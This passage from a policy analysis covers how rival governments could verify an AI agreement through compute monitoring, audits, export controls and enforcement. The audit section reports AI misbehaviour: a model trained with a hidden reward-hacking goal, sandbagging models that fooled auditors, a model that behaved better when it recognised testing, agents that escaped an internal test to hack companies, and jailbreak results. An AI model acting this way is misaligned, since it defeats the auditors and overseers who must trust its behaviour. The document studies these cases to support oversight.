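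A network device can be much simpler and use older kinds of chip, which the two countries could make together or inspect more easily. Harack and colleagues estimate that devices outside the AI chip might take as little as several months of focused work. Yet they judge that governments cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today and would need a few years of serious effort to become able to. The full system also needs secure buildings, constant monitoring and a trusted place to repeat computations.

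Baker and colleagues also warn that operators will probably be able to defeat the technical methods until research advances. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, but argues that they don't have to be tamper-proof. As in nuclear inspections, it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence.

Inspectors and whistleblowers need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They are useful mainly because they fail for different reasons than machines do, so a flaw in a chip would not stop an engineer from reporting a secret training run. Scholars from the United States, China and elsewhere have started to study the options together. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) drew on earlier cooperation between the two countries to explore what they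 could and could not verify.

### Weights, customers and military secrets

Each method is meant to limit the transparency–security trade-off by giving inspectors an answer without the data behind it. Hashes hide the data well only if they cover enough text. A typical model has about 200,000 possible tokens, so if each hash covered one token in a standard package, inspectors could compute every possible hash in advance and look up each token a customer received. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each package, or calculating each hash over a longer stretch of traffic.

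Repeating the work is riskier, because the verification cluster needs the real prompts and the model's weights. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build, inspect and guard together. The operator being checked would send it encrypted data, agreed software would run the check, and the inspectors would learn only whether the work complied with the rules. The two sides would also have to agree where to put it. A building that held the weights of both countries' best models would be a very attractive target for spies, and Harack and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to keep its data safe from everyone.

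A very precise power sensor could be used for spying, even though it reveals no text directly. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from chips' physical signals. Their own sensor took 10 million readings a second, while the building meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated could work with two a second. The slower meter should reveal much less, so a government may find it easier to accept, but it provides weaker evidence.

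Military work is the hardest to keep secret. Even if inspectors never saw a prompt, a sudden rise in a military cluster's traffic or power use could warn a rival of an operation. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors learn less from a visit. They also suggest research into data centres in containers, which inspectors could check before the military moved them to a secret location.

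Negotiators could also exempt a small number of military chips. The 10²⁶-FLOP training run that would take 90 days on 32,000 chips would take almost eight years on 1,000. An exemption of that size would let an army keep some work secret without giving it enough compute for a forbidden frontier model. But the exemption would have to shrink as training became more efficient, and each side would need to be confident that the other had not exceeded it.

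### Why research is harder to check than training

MIRI's draft would also restrict research on more efficient algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check such a rule. It cites a study which found that developers needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. MIRI's draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored data centres, so much of the research it would restrict could take place on unmonitored chips.

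Research is also harder to recognise. A large training run has a measurable size, but a small experiment might be forbidden, harmless or useful for safety, depending on the idea behind it. To tell which, inspectors would have to read the code and understand its purpose. Monitors couldn't distinguish research by an AI model from ordinary serving by measuring power use. They would have to analyse users' prompts and the models' outputs, which would intrude on customers far more than hashes do.

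Large data centres still give inspectors some leverage. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so developers need big clusters to test their ideas and profit from them. Scher recommends checking the code of training runs on monitored chips for new methods. An automated reviewer could report only violations and keep the rest of the code private, but both sides would have to trust its judgement and make sure it saw the code that actually ran. Inspectors might also want to check the training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents ways for a developer to prove which data produced a model, but Scher says these methods need more work before inspectors could use them.

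Of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue, the ones that governments could introduce most easily involve people:

- Whistleblowers could receive rewards and protection. An American programme for reporting financial crime has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- Auditors could work permanently inside AI companies, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.
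- Inspectors could interview researchers and search suspicious sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such searches, although no country has ever requested one.

A ban would probably stop much of the research even if inspectors could not see all of it, because most companies and investors avoid serious crimes. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate would also hardly apply to a secret government project, because the government itself would have ordered the staff to break the rules.

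Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and automated research makes it worse. A secret project now needs both chips and skilled people, who may reveal it. If AI models did all the research, the project would need far fewer people, and inspectors would lose many potential witnesses. Closer surveillance of researchers would not solve this, and a government could use the same powers to suppress legitimate science or watch its political opponents.

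## Independent audits of AI models

Independent auditors can check things that chip counts and power meters cannot show, such as whether a model will help someone make a weapon or whether a company follows its own safety rules. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that six American companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement does not specify how much those auditors may see. Neither the United States nor China has let the other examine its developers' unreleased models.

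### From a claim to a consequence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Testing a model is only one part of this. Miles Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and several co-authors work for organisations that test models. Some of them would gain from a law requiring audits, though they also know the practical problems well.

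Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. An audit of that claim has six steps:

1. Claim: the auditors establish exactly what the developer is promising. A model can refuse a direct request far more easily than it can withstand an expert who spends a week trying to trick it.
2. Access: the developer provides the model, the filters around it and the records of its own tests.
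3. Tests: biologists ask for dangerous help, openly and in disguise, while security experts look for ways around the filters.
4. Judgement: the auditors compare the results with a standard, for example that no expert obtains usable instructions within 100 hours.
5. Report: they describe what they examined, how confident they are and what they could not check.
6. Consequence: the developer repairs the fault or delays the release, or someone with power over the developer makes it do so.

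The standard for passing an audit has to be set before the tests begin. Otherwise the developer and the auditors can argue afterwards about whether five successful attacks in a thousand are too many. The developer should be able to correct factual errors in the audit report but not influence its conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has used it. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in July 2026 escaped from an internal test, so an audit of released products alone would not have covered them. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

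A correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review slow-moving matters such as management, return after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically in between.

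Audits also differ in how much they prove. Brundage and colleagues sort them into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At AAL-1, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-3 depends on fewer assumptions still, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level. Rival governments would probably need something close to AAL-4, since each would suspect the other's companies of deception.

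### What each kind of access reveals

Many testers can only type questions into a model, as a customer would. A single dangerous answer proves that the safeguards can fail, but safe answers don't prove that they always work. As with samples of a data centre's records, the failure rate could still be 0.1 percent after 3,000 safe answers to random questions. At that rate, 100 out of 100,000 similar requests a day could succeed. Real attackers also choose their questions carefully, so a random sample understates the danger.

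Access to a model's internals lets auditors search for behaviour that their questions did not trigger. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the automated systems that rate AI answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered the goal, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. Because the successful teams had both, the experiment does not show how much the weights and the data each contributed.

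Auditors with internal access can still miss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar game with sandbagging models, and its auditors could not reliably tell them from honest ones. Questioning the models failed because the sandbagging ones convincingly imitated weaker models. A little extra training brought out the hidden ability, but it also improved some of the honest models, so an auditor could have wrongly accused them of sandbagging.

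Models may also behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. Researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this recognition, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Auditors can run this check only if they have access to the model's internals, not just its answers.

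Staff and documents can show whether a company takes its own test results seriously, which auditors cannot learn by questioning a model. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to company emails the newspaper saw, executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks.

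Auditors can also use records to check promises about spending and effort. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control superintelligence. *Fortune* reported the next year that the team had never received it. An auditor with the company's compute records could have confirmed or refuted that report, whereas outsiders had to rely on anonymous sources.

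A company's own employees can do some of the auditing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes internal auditors who report directly to the board, not to the managers whose work they check. Such auditors would know the company well and could be present all year. But their careers would depend on the company, so a rival government would give their findings little weight.

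### The rules in Europe and the American states

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary guide that developers of general-purpose AI can follow to help show that they comply with the AI Act, although following it does not prove that they do. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should have qualified outside evaluators test them for the most serious risks. A developer may skip these tests if the new model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

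The developer chooses the evaluators. It sends a full report to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary where the public needs one to assess the risks. It does not need permission to release a model. But since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to examine models itself, appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

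American states rely more on disclosure. California's 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that covers any role outside evaluators played in assessing it. The law does not require an outside audit. A 2024 bill would have required one every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027 and creates an office to oversee developers. Duball finds that state legislatures are now focusing on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions about people.

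### The White House accord

Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok, which now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control in the two-page text:

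- controls to monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them.

The auditor would therefore examine the company's controls, not necessarily the model, and a company with a well-run monitoring system could still have a dangerous model. The White House used broader wording in December, when it announced that the companies would hire an auditor to "monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Neither text makes clear whether the auditor may see a model's weights, interview its makers or examine models that the company uses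 only internally.

The companies also agreed to an odd schedule, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out in full. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Their minimum standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have no firm standards to measure against in their first month. The companies only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, and they have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

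Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. As Mascellino and Stan describe it, the accord does not require anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government, and it provides for no penalty. Duball reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", praised the industry's "self-policing" and told journalists that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not name any members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

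| Rule | Who chooses the auditor | What becomes public | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | The developer; the Commission can appoint its own experts | A summary, where needed | The Commission, usually after release |
| California law | Nobody, since the law requires no audit | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Nobody under this law |
| White House accord | The company | No audit findings | The company itself |
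| US executive order of June 2026 | The government tests the model | The testing framework remains secret | Nobody under the order, but see the export controls below |

Courts and insurers could impose some of the consequences the accord lacks. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports. An insurer that might have to pay for such an attack has reason to demand a thorough audit before it sells a policy. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to settle whether ordinary policies may exclude harm caused by AI. They also suggest that public bodies buy only from companies that accept audits, with the strictest requirements for health and defence.

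### The order against Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could take a frontier model off the market within a day. At the start of that month, Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which called for a voluntary testing framework. Developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful new model before offering it to other trusted partners. According to BGR Group (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

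On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos that anyone could use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic cut off access for all its customers the same day, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It probably had no quick way to check every customer's nationality.

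The department withdrew the letter at the end of June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, the danger that they would reach the wrong users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access to Fable returned on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Jeffrey Kessler, a senior department official, later told Congress that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

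The government skipped most of the steps of an audit and went almost straight to the consequence. The testing framework did not yet exist, so Anthropic had no public standard to meet, and outsiders had no report to help them judge whether the models were dangerous or what had changed by the end of the month. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the intervention "arbitrary" and suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic for resisting military uses of its models. This may be wrong, but the government could not easily disprove it without a published procedure. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases.

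Later in June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of users whom the government had vetted. It said this kind of government access should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The executive order expressly creates no licensing system, and Just Security points out that it cites no law that would permit one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) still describes the result as licensing in practice.

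The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for its release so that Congress could use it to write a law. Secrecy can be justified for individual test questions, because a developer could train its model to pass them, but it is harder to justify for the rules on who gets tested, how long the tests take and what happens to a model that fails. China would learn little of military value from those rules, and without them it could not treat American approval as evidence of anything.

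### What government testers have found and missed

Government institutes are good at finding weak safeguards. In 2024 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Testers could get past the model's built-in refusals in most cases. In 2025 the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them had about a 50% chance of taking control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day.

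These cases show that outside testers catch faults that a well-funded company has missed. Cooperation has been easy because the companies had invited the institutes, could fix each flaw quickly and lost nothing by publishing an account afterwards. The arrangement would face a much harder test if an institute found that a model was too dangerous to release at all, since the institutes had no power to enforce such a finding.

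An international network of such institutes has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. By mid-2025 the network had run three joint exercises, in which institutes gave the same models the same tasks in several languages. Small choices, such as how many attempts a model gets, changed the scores. The testers also had to read the models' transcripts, because automated grading got some of them wrong. If friendly governments can get different results from the same model, rivals would need to agree on every setting in advance. Otherwise, each could blame an unwelcome result on the method.

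Short testing periods also limit audits. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Passing a short test is therefore weaker evidence than it was a few years ago.

Governments can also test a rival's models without its permission if the developer lets anyone download them. In 2025 CAISI examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the study. Officials used the report to promote American AI, which gave Beijing an easy reason to dismiss it. But anyone with the same weights and methods can repeat much of the work. China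 cannot examine the leading American models in the same way because their developers keep the weights secret.

### What would convince a rival government

A government that receives a good audit report from its rival cannot be sure that the auditors tested the model the rival actually uses. Test results have misrepresented products before. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. In 2025 Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model to a popular ranking, where it came second. The publicly downloadable version later came 32nd.

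Auditors could record a hash of the weights they test, and inspectors could use the methods for checking data centres to confirm that the same model is answering customers. Auditors would also have to record the model's hidden instructions and filters, since changing these can make a safe model dangerous even if the weights stay the same. Developers update models often, so the two sides would need a rule on which changes require a new audit. Even a match would not prove that the company has no stronger model in reserve.

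The tests have to convince both sides. Each government could write half the questions and keep them sealed until the model was somewhere nobody could retrain it. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when each side measured an underground nuclear test at the other's site, using methods they had argued about for years. The experiment helped the two governments agree on how to verify a treaty limiting the size of such tests, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

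Testing what a model knows about weapons is risky because good test questions can reveal what their writers know. If an American test checked whether a model could improve a nerve agent, Chinese chemists might learn something from the questions and more from the answers. Running the test in a secure room could keep both hidden. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency took a similar approach from 1996 to 2002, when they worked on machines to check plutonium from dismantled weapons. The machines measured secret properties of the metal but showed inspectors only a green or red light.

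The owner of the secret worries that such a machine will leak it, and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged the machine to give a passing result. One solution is to build several identical machines and let the inspectors choose one at random for the test and another to take apart. Inspectors could treat the computers used in an AI audit the same way, though these are far more complicated than a radiation detector, and nobody can fully examine an advanced chip. They could carry out such an audit in the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. The plutonium machines are a limited precedent, because the three parties never put them into regular use.

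Mixed teams would make it harder for either side to misreport a result. Brazil and Argentina, which had once run rival nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 under which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. However, the two countries had already stopped treating each other as enemies, whereas the United States and China would be trying to build trust through the inspections.

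In 2025 two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. The exchange was limited, since neither company shared weights and each could already use the other's models as a customer. The American and Chinese governments could start on a similarly small scale by separately testing the same downloadable model, with agreed settings, and comparing results. Neither would reveal secrets, and they would learn how often they disagree about basic facts.

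### Military models and stolen weights

Armed forces will not let a rival's auditors examine the models that help them plan operations, and the EU's AI Act excludes military systems. One remedy is to audit the commercial model on which the military version is based, before the army adds its own data and instructions. This would catch dangers already present in the commercial model. But later training can undo its safeguards. In 2023 researchers removed most of the refusals from a Llama 2 model for less than $200. Auditors of the base model would therefore learn little about how a modified version will behave.

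People with security clearance could audit the military version for their own government. As a precedent, the American agency that maintains nuclear weapons has tested Claude since 2024 for answers that might help someone build such a weapon. Anthropic's own staff cannot do this testing alone because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Such an audit could protect Americans from a badly designed military model, but China would have to take the result on trust. A treaty would probably have to exclude military models, which is another reason to cap the number of exempt military chips.

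Developers have their own reason to limit auditors' access, because someone could steal the model. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a wallet. Auditors can study it without taking a copy if they work on the developer's premises and leave their devices outside. The developer can also limit the speed of the room's outgoing connection. At one megabit a second, sending out a terabyte would take about 93 days, so a thief with a week's access could steal less than a tenth of the model that way.

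Ideas are harder to contain, because an auditor who understands how a company trains its models can remember the method. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the team, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, in either direction. Such rules work less well between rival countries, since an American court cannot punish a Chinese inspector who has gone home. For information too sensitive for any outsider to read, an AI system could produce a summary or answer agreed questions, but both sides would have to trust that system.

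### Too few auditors, paid by their clients

Few people combine expertise in AI, security, biology and corporate management, and AI companies pay most of them more than an auditor could. The six signatories of the accord gave themselves 28 days from announcing the deadline to hire their auditors. The EU code's exception for developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator also shows how few there are. Brundage and colleagues propose that small specialist organizations work together on each audit, that auditors automate whatever they can, and that accreditation have several grades. They warn that the field must grow quickly without lowering its quality. These aims conflict because lowering the standards for auditors is the fastest way to increase their number.

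Auditors who depend on a client for income may hesitate to criticise it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many of these other services to the same client and created a board to inspect their work. In 2023 that board still found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed.

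Auditors can report much more accurately when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. Smokestack emissions are easier to measure than an AI model, so repeating an AI auditor's tests may not expose careless work as reliably, but no comparable evidence supports letting AI companies choose their own auditors.

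Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that researchers urgently explore other ways to pay for audits. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting board, that could withdraw accreditation. A common fund could be simple to run. Developers would pay in according to their revenue, and an independent body would assign each one an auditor and have another team repeat a sample of the tests.

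An international body could assign auditors in the same way, but governments would want a say in who is chosen. States can already reject individual nuclear inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used this right to exclude several of the most experienced ones. An AI agreement could let each side reject a fixed number of auditors a year, so that it could act on real concerns about spying but could not exclude every competent auditor.

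## Responding to violations and keeping states in the agreement

No court or police force could make the United States or China obey an AI agreement. If one of them broke it, the other would have to judge the evidence and respond before the violation gave its rival a lasting advantage. In Gan's main example, it would have 12 months to do this at first and less as the pause goes on, but arms control disputes have often taken years. An agreement can also end without any violation, because a new government does not want it or other countries refuse to take part.

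### From a suspicion to a finding

Suppose American satellites find large new chillers on a warehouse in western China that China has not declared as a data centre. The building could be a data centre with 20,000 chips or a cold store for food. Washington could ask for an explanation and then request an inspection, but under MIRI's draft agreement both countries would have to approve the visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and the accused state must admit the inspectors to the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

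If both governments must agree on what the evidence proves, the accused government can block any finding, so the injured country will probably decide alone and try to persuade its allies. This can take years. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. Russia kept denying the violation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

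The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a faster procedure, known as snapback. After a formal complaint, UN sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China disputed that this was legal. An AI agreement could similarly let each side resume development 30 days after a complaint unless both agreed it was settled. But a government that wanted to leave anyway could file a false complaint.

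Many alarms are likely to be false, because cheating should be rare. Suppose a country has a 5 percent chance of cheating in a given year. Monitoring detects 90 percent of cheating but also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of honest years. In 1,000 such years, it would raise 45 true alarms and about 48 false ones, so a single alarm would be slightly more likely to be false than true.

The first response should therefore be one that a government can undo. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, in which the United States promised food aid, inspectors visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. In an AI dispute, the accused state could shut down the suspected site during an inspection, while the accusing state prepared its own chips for training but did not start. A false alarm would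 then delay both sides by a few weeks.

### Which responses would work in time

| Response | Speed | Would a government carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Resume development | Weeks, if staff and chips are ready | Probably, unless it fears the race more than falling behind |
| Stop selling chips | Too slow to stop a training run on installed chips | Probably; the United States already restricts sales |
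| Cut off rented computing | As little as a day | Probably, despite objections from the companies that sell it |
| Impose trade or financial sanctions | Months or years | Uncertain, because both economies would suffer |
| Sabotage the project | Hours to months | Possibly in secret; an open attack could start a war |

A country can resume development without any other country's help, but as Gan found, the threat to do so is credible only if the injured country would be better off racing than waiting. A smaller response could save the agreement. If one country trained a model with ten times the permitted compute, the other could claim the right to do the same once and leave the remaining limits in place. That would remove most of the cheater's gain without starting an unlimited race, unless the first violation had already been decisive.

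Sanctions hurt the country that imposes them as well as the target, which makes them hard to sustain. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China answered with 125 percent. About a month later, after trade between them had fallen sharply, they agreed to cut the rates to 30 and 10 percent. Such pressure can get a government to negotiate, but a secret training run may take only three months and could finish before the negotiations do.

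### Chips and minerals as pressure

An embargo on chips would limit what a country could do next, but it would not stop the 90-day training run described earlier, because the 32,000 chips for that run would already be in the building. If a country's compute was doubling every six months and an embargo stopped all new supply, a year later the country would have a quarter of the compute it had expected.

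Rented computing is easier to cut off quickly. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rules cover exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, ChinaTechNews reports in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Exporters also need licences for five more countries, Johnson writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, lists Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The rules took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes'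 *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Threatening to cut off China's access to computing deters it only while it still has access to lose. Washington has weakened that threat by restricting access before any agreement exists, though it can still offer to lift the controls as a reward. IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to give the United States more time and leverage, but these controls would provide leverage in a negotiation only if Washington were willing to relax them in return for Chinese restraint.

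If American chip controls change because of a scandal or a quarrel between officials, China cannot tell what it would have to do to get them lifted. The *Wall Street Journal* linked the November rule to a controversy around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as head of Nvidia. ChinaTechNews reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also clashed over chip exports earlier that month.

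American officials were preparing for a Chinese response to the rule, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks some carmakers in the United States and Europe had to stop production lines. Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May, then lifted those limits in July as part of a truce. Because each country can hurt the other's industry, both may hesitate to punish a small violation.

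China's chip industry will weaken American pressure over time. In 2023 its largest chipmaker, SMIC, produced an advanced processor for a Huawei phone even though export controls had kept it from buying ASML's best machines. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips, which suggests that Beijing will accept slower progress in return for independence. China is still far from that independence. The scenario *AI 2040* puts the American share of the world's AI compute before an agreement at 80 percent and China's at 8 percent. If Washington wants to trade access to chips for limits on AI, its offer is probably worth more now than it will be in ten years.

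### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue, much as Katzke and Futerman did, that states will attack a rival's project rather than let it build superintelligence. Frontier data centres are hard to hide or defend, so each power can threaten to disable the other's project, which could deter both from seeking dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

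A state could escalate its attacks gradually, starting with spying and secretly corrupting a training run, then openly attacking a data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bombing the building. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, so that a small attack does not look like the start of a war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities and using inspections to reduce mistakes.

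Under MAIM, a state attacks first to stop a project from succeeding, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to retaliate. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) use this difference to answer critics who say the victim might not know who attacked it. They argue that the sabotage would delay the project either way.

Critics have also asked why the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a country loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because it would push developers towards less dangerous methods and make them spend money on protection. This is a weaker claim than saying that sabotage would prevent superintelligence.

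Detection is a more serious problem. The clearest red line in MAIM is fully autonomous AI research, in which models design their successors without people. But models already do a growing share of research, and there may be no obvious point at which it becomes fully autonomous. Chip counts and power meters would not show the change. David Abecassis, a MIRI researcher, objects that such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections this would take months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier warning signs.

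A mistaken attack could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. In 1998 the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan because a soil sample seemed to contain an ingredient of nerve gas, but the evidence later looked weak. Sudan could not hit back, but China could, and it has nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a race towards superintelligence would create these dangers even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that agreed warnings would reduce them. They are probably right that the temptation to attack would exist anyway, but clear warnings do not help a government that is wrong about what its rival is doing.

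AI sabotage has been compared to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which have had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them within about a year. American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025 also delayed the programme, but they led Iran to stop cooperating with inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A government might well sabotage a data centre in secret to gain a few months, but it would be much less likely to bomb one in China or the United States.

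### The stages of Plan A

The fullest design for a US–China agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a recommendation, not a forecast, as the launch post for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* explains. Without an agreement, superintelligence arrives in the scenario in 2030, and with one it arrives in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, and hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, describe how the plan would work:

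1. Both countries declare their compute, and the whole world stops training new models. People can still use existing ones.
2. American and Chinese auditors take joint control of new chip supplies and trace existing chips. They expect to find 98.5 percent and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect.
3. After long negotiations, companies resume training. They must publish their research methods, and both countries raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate.
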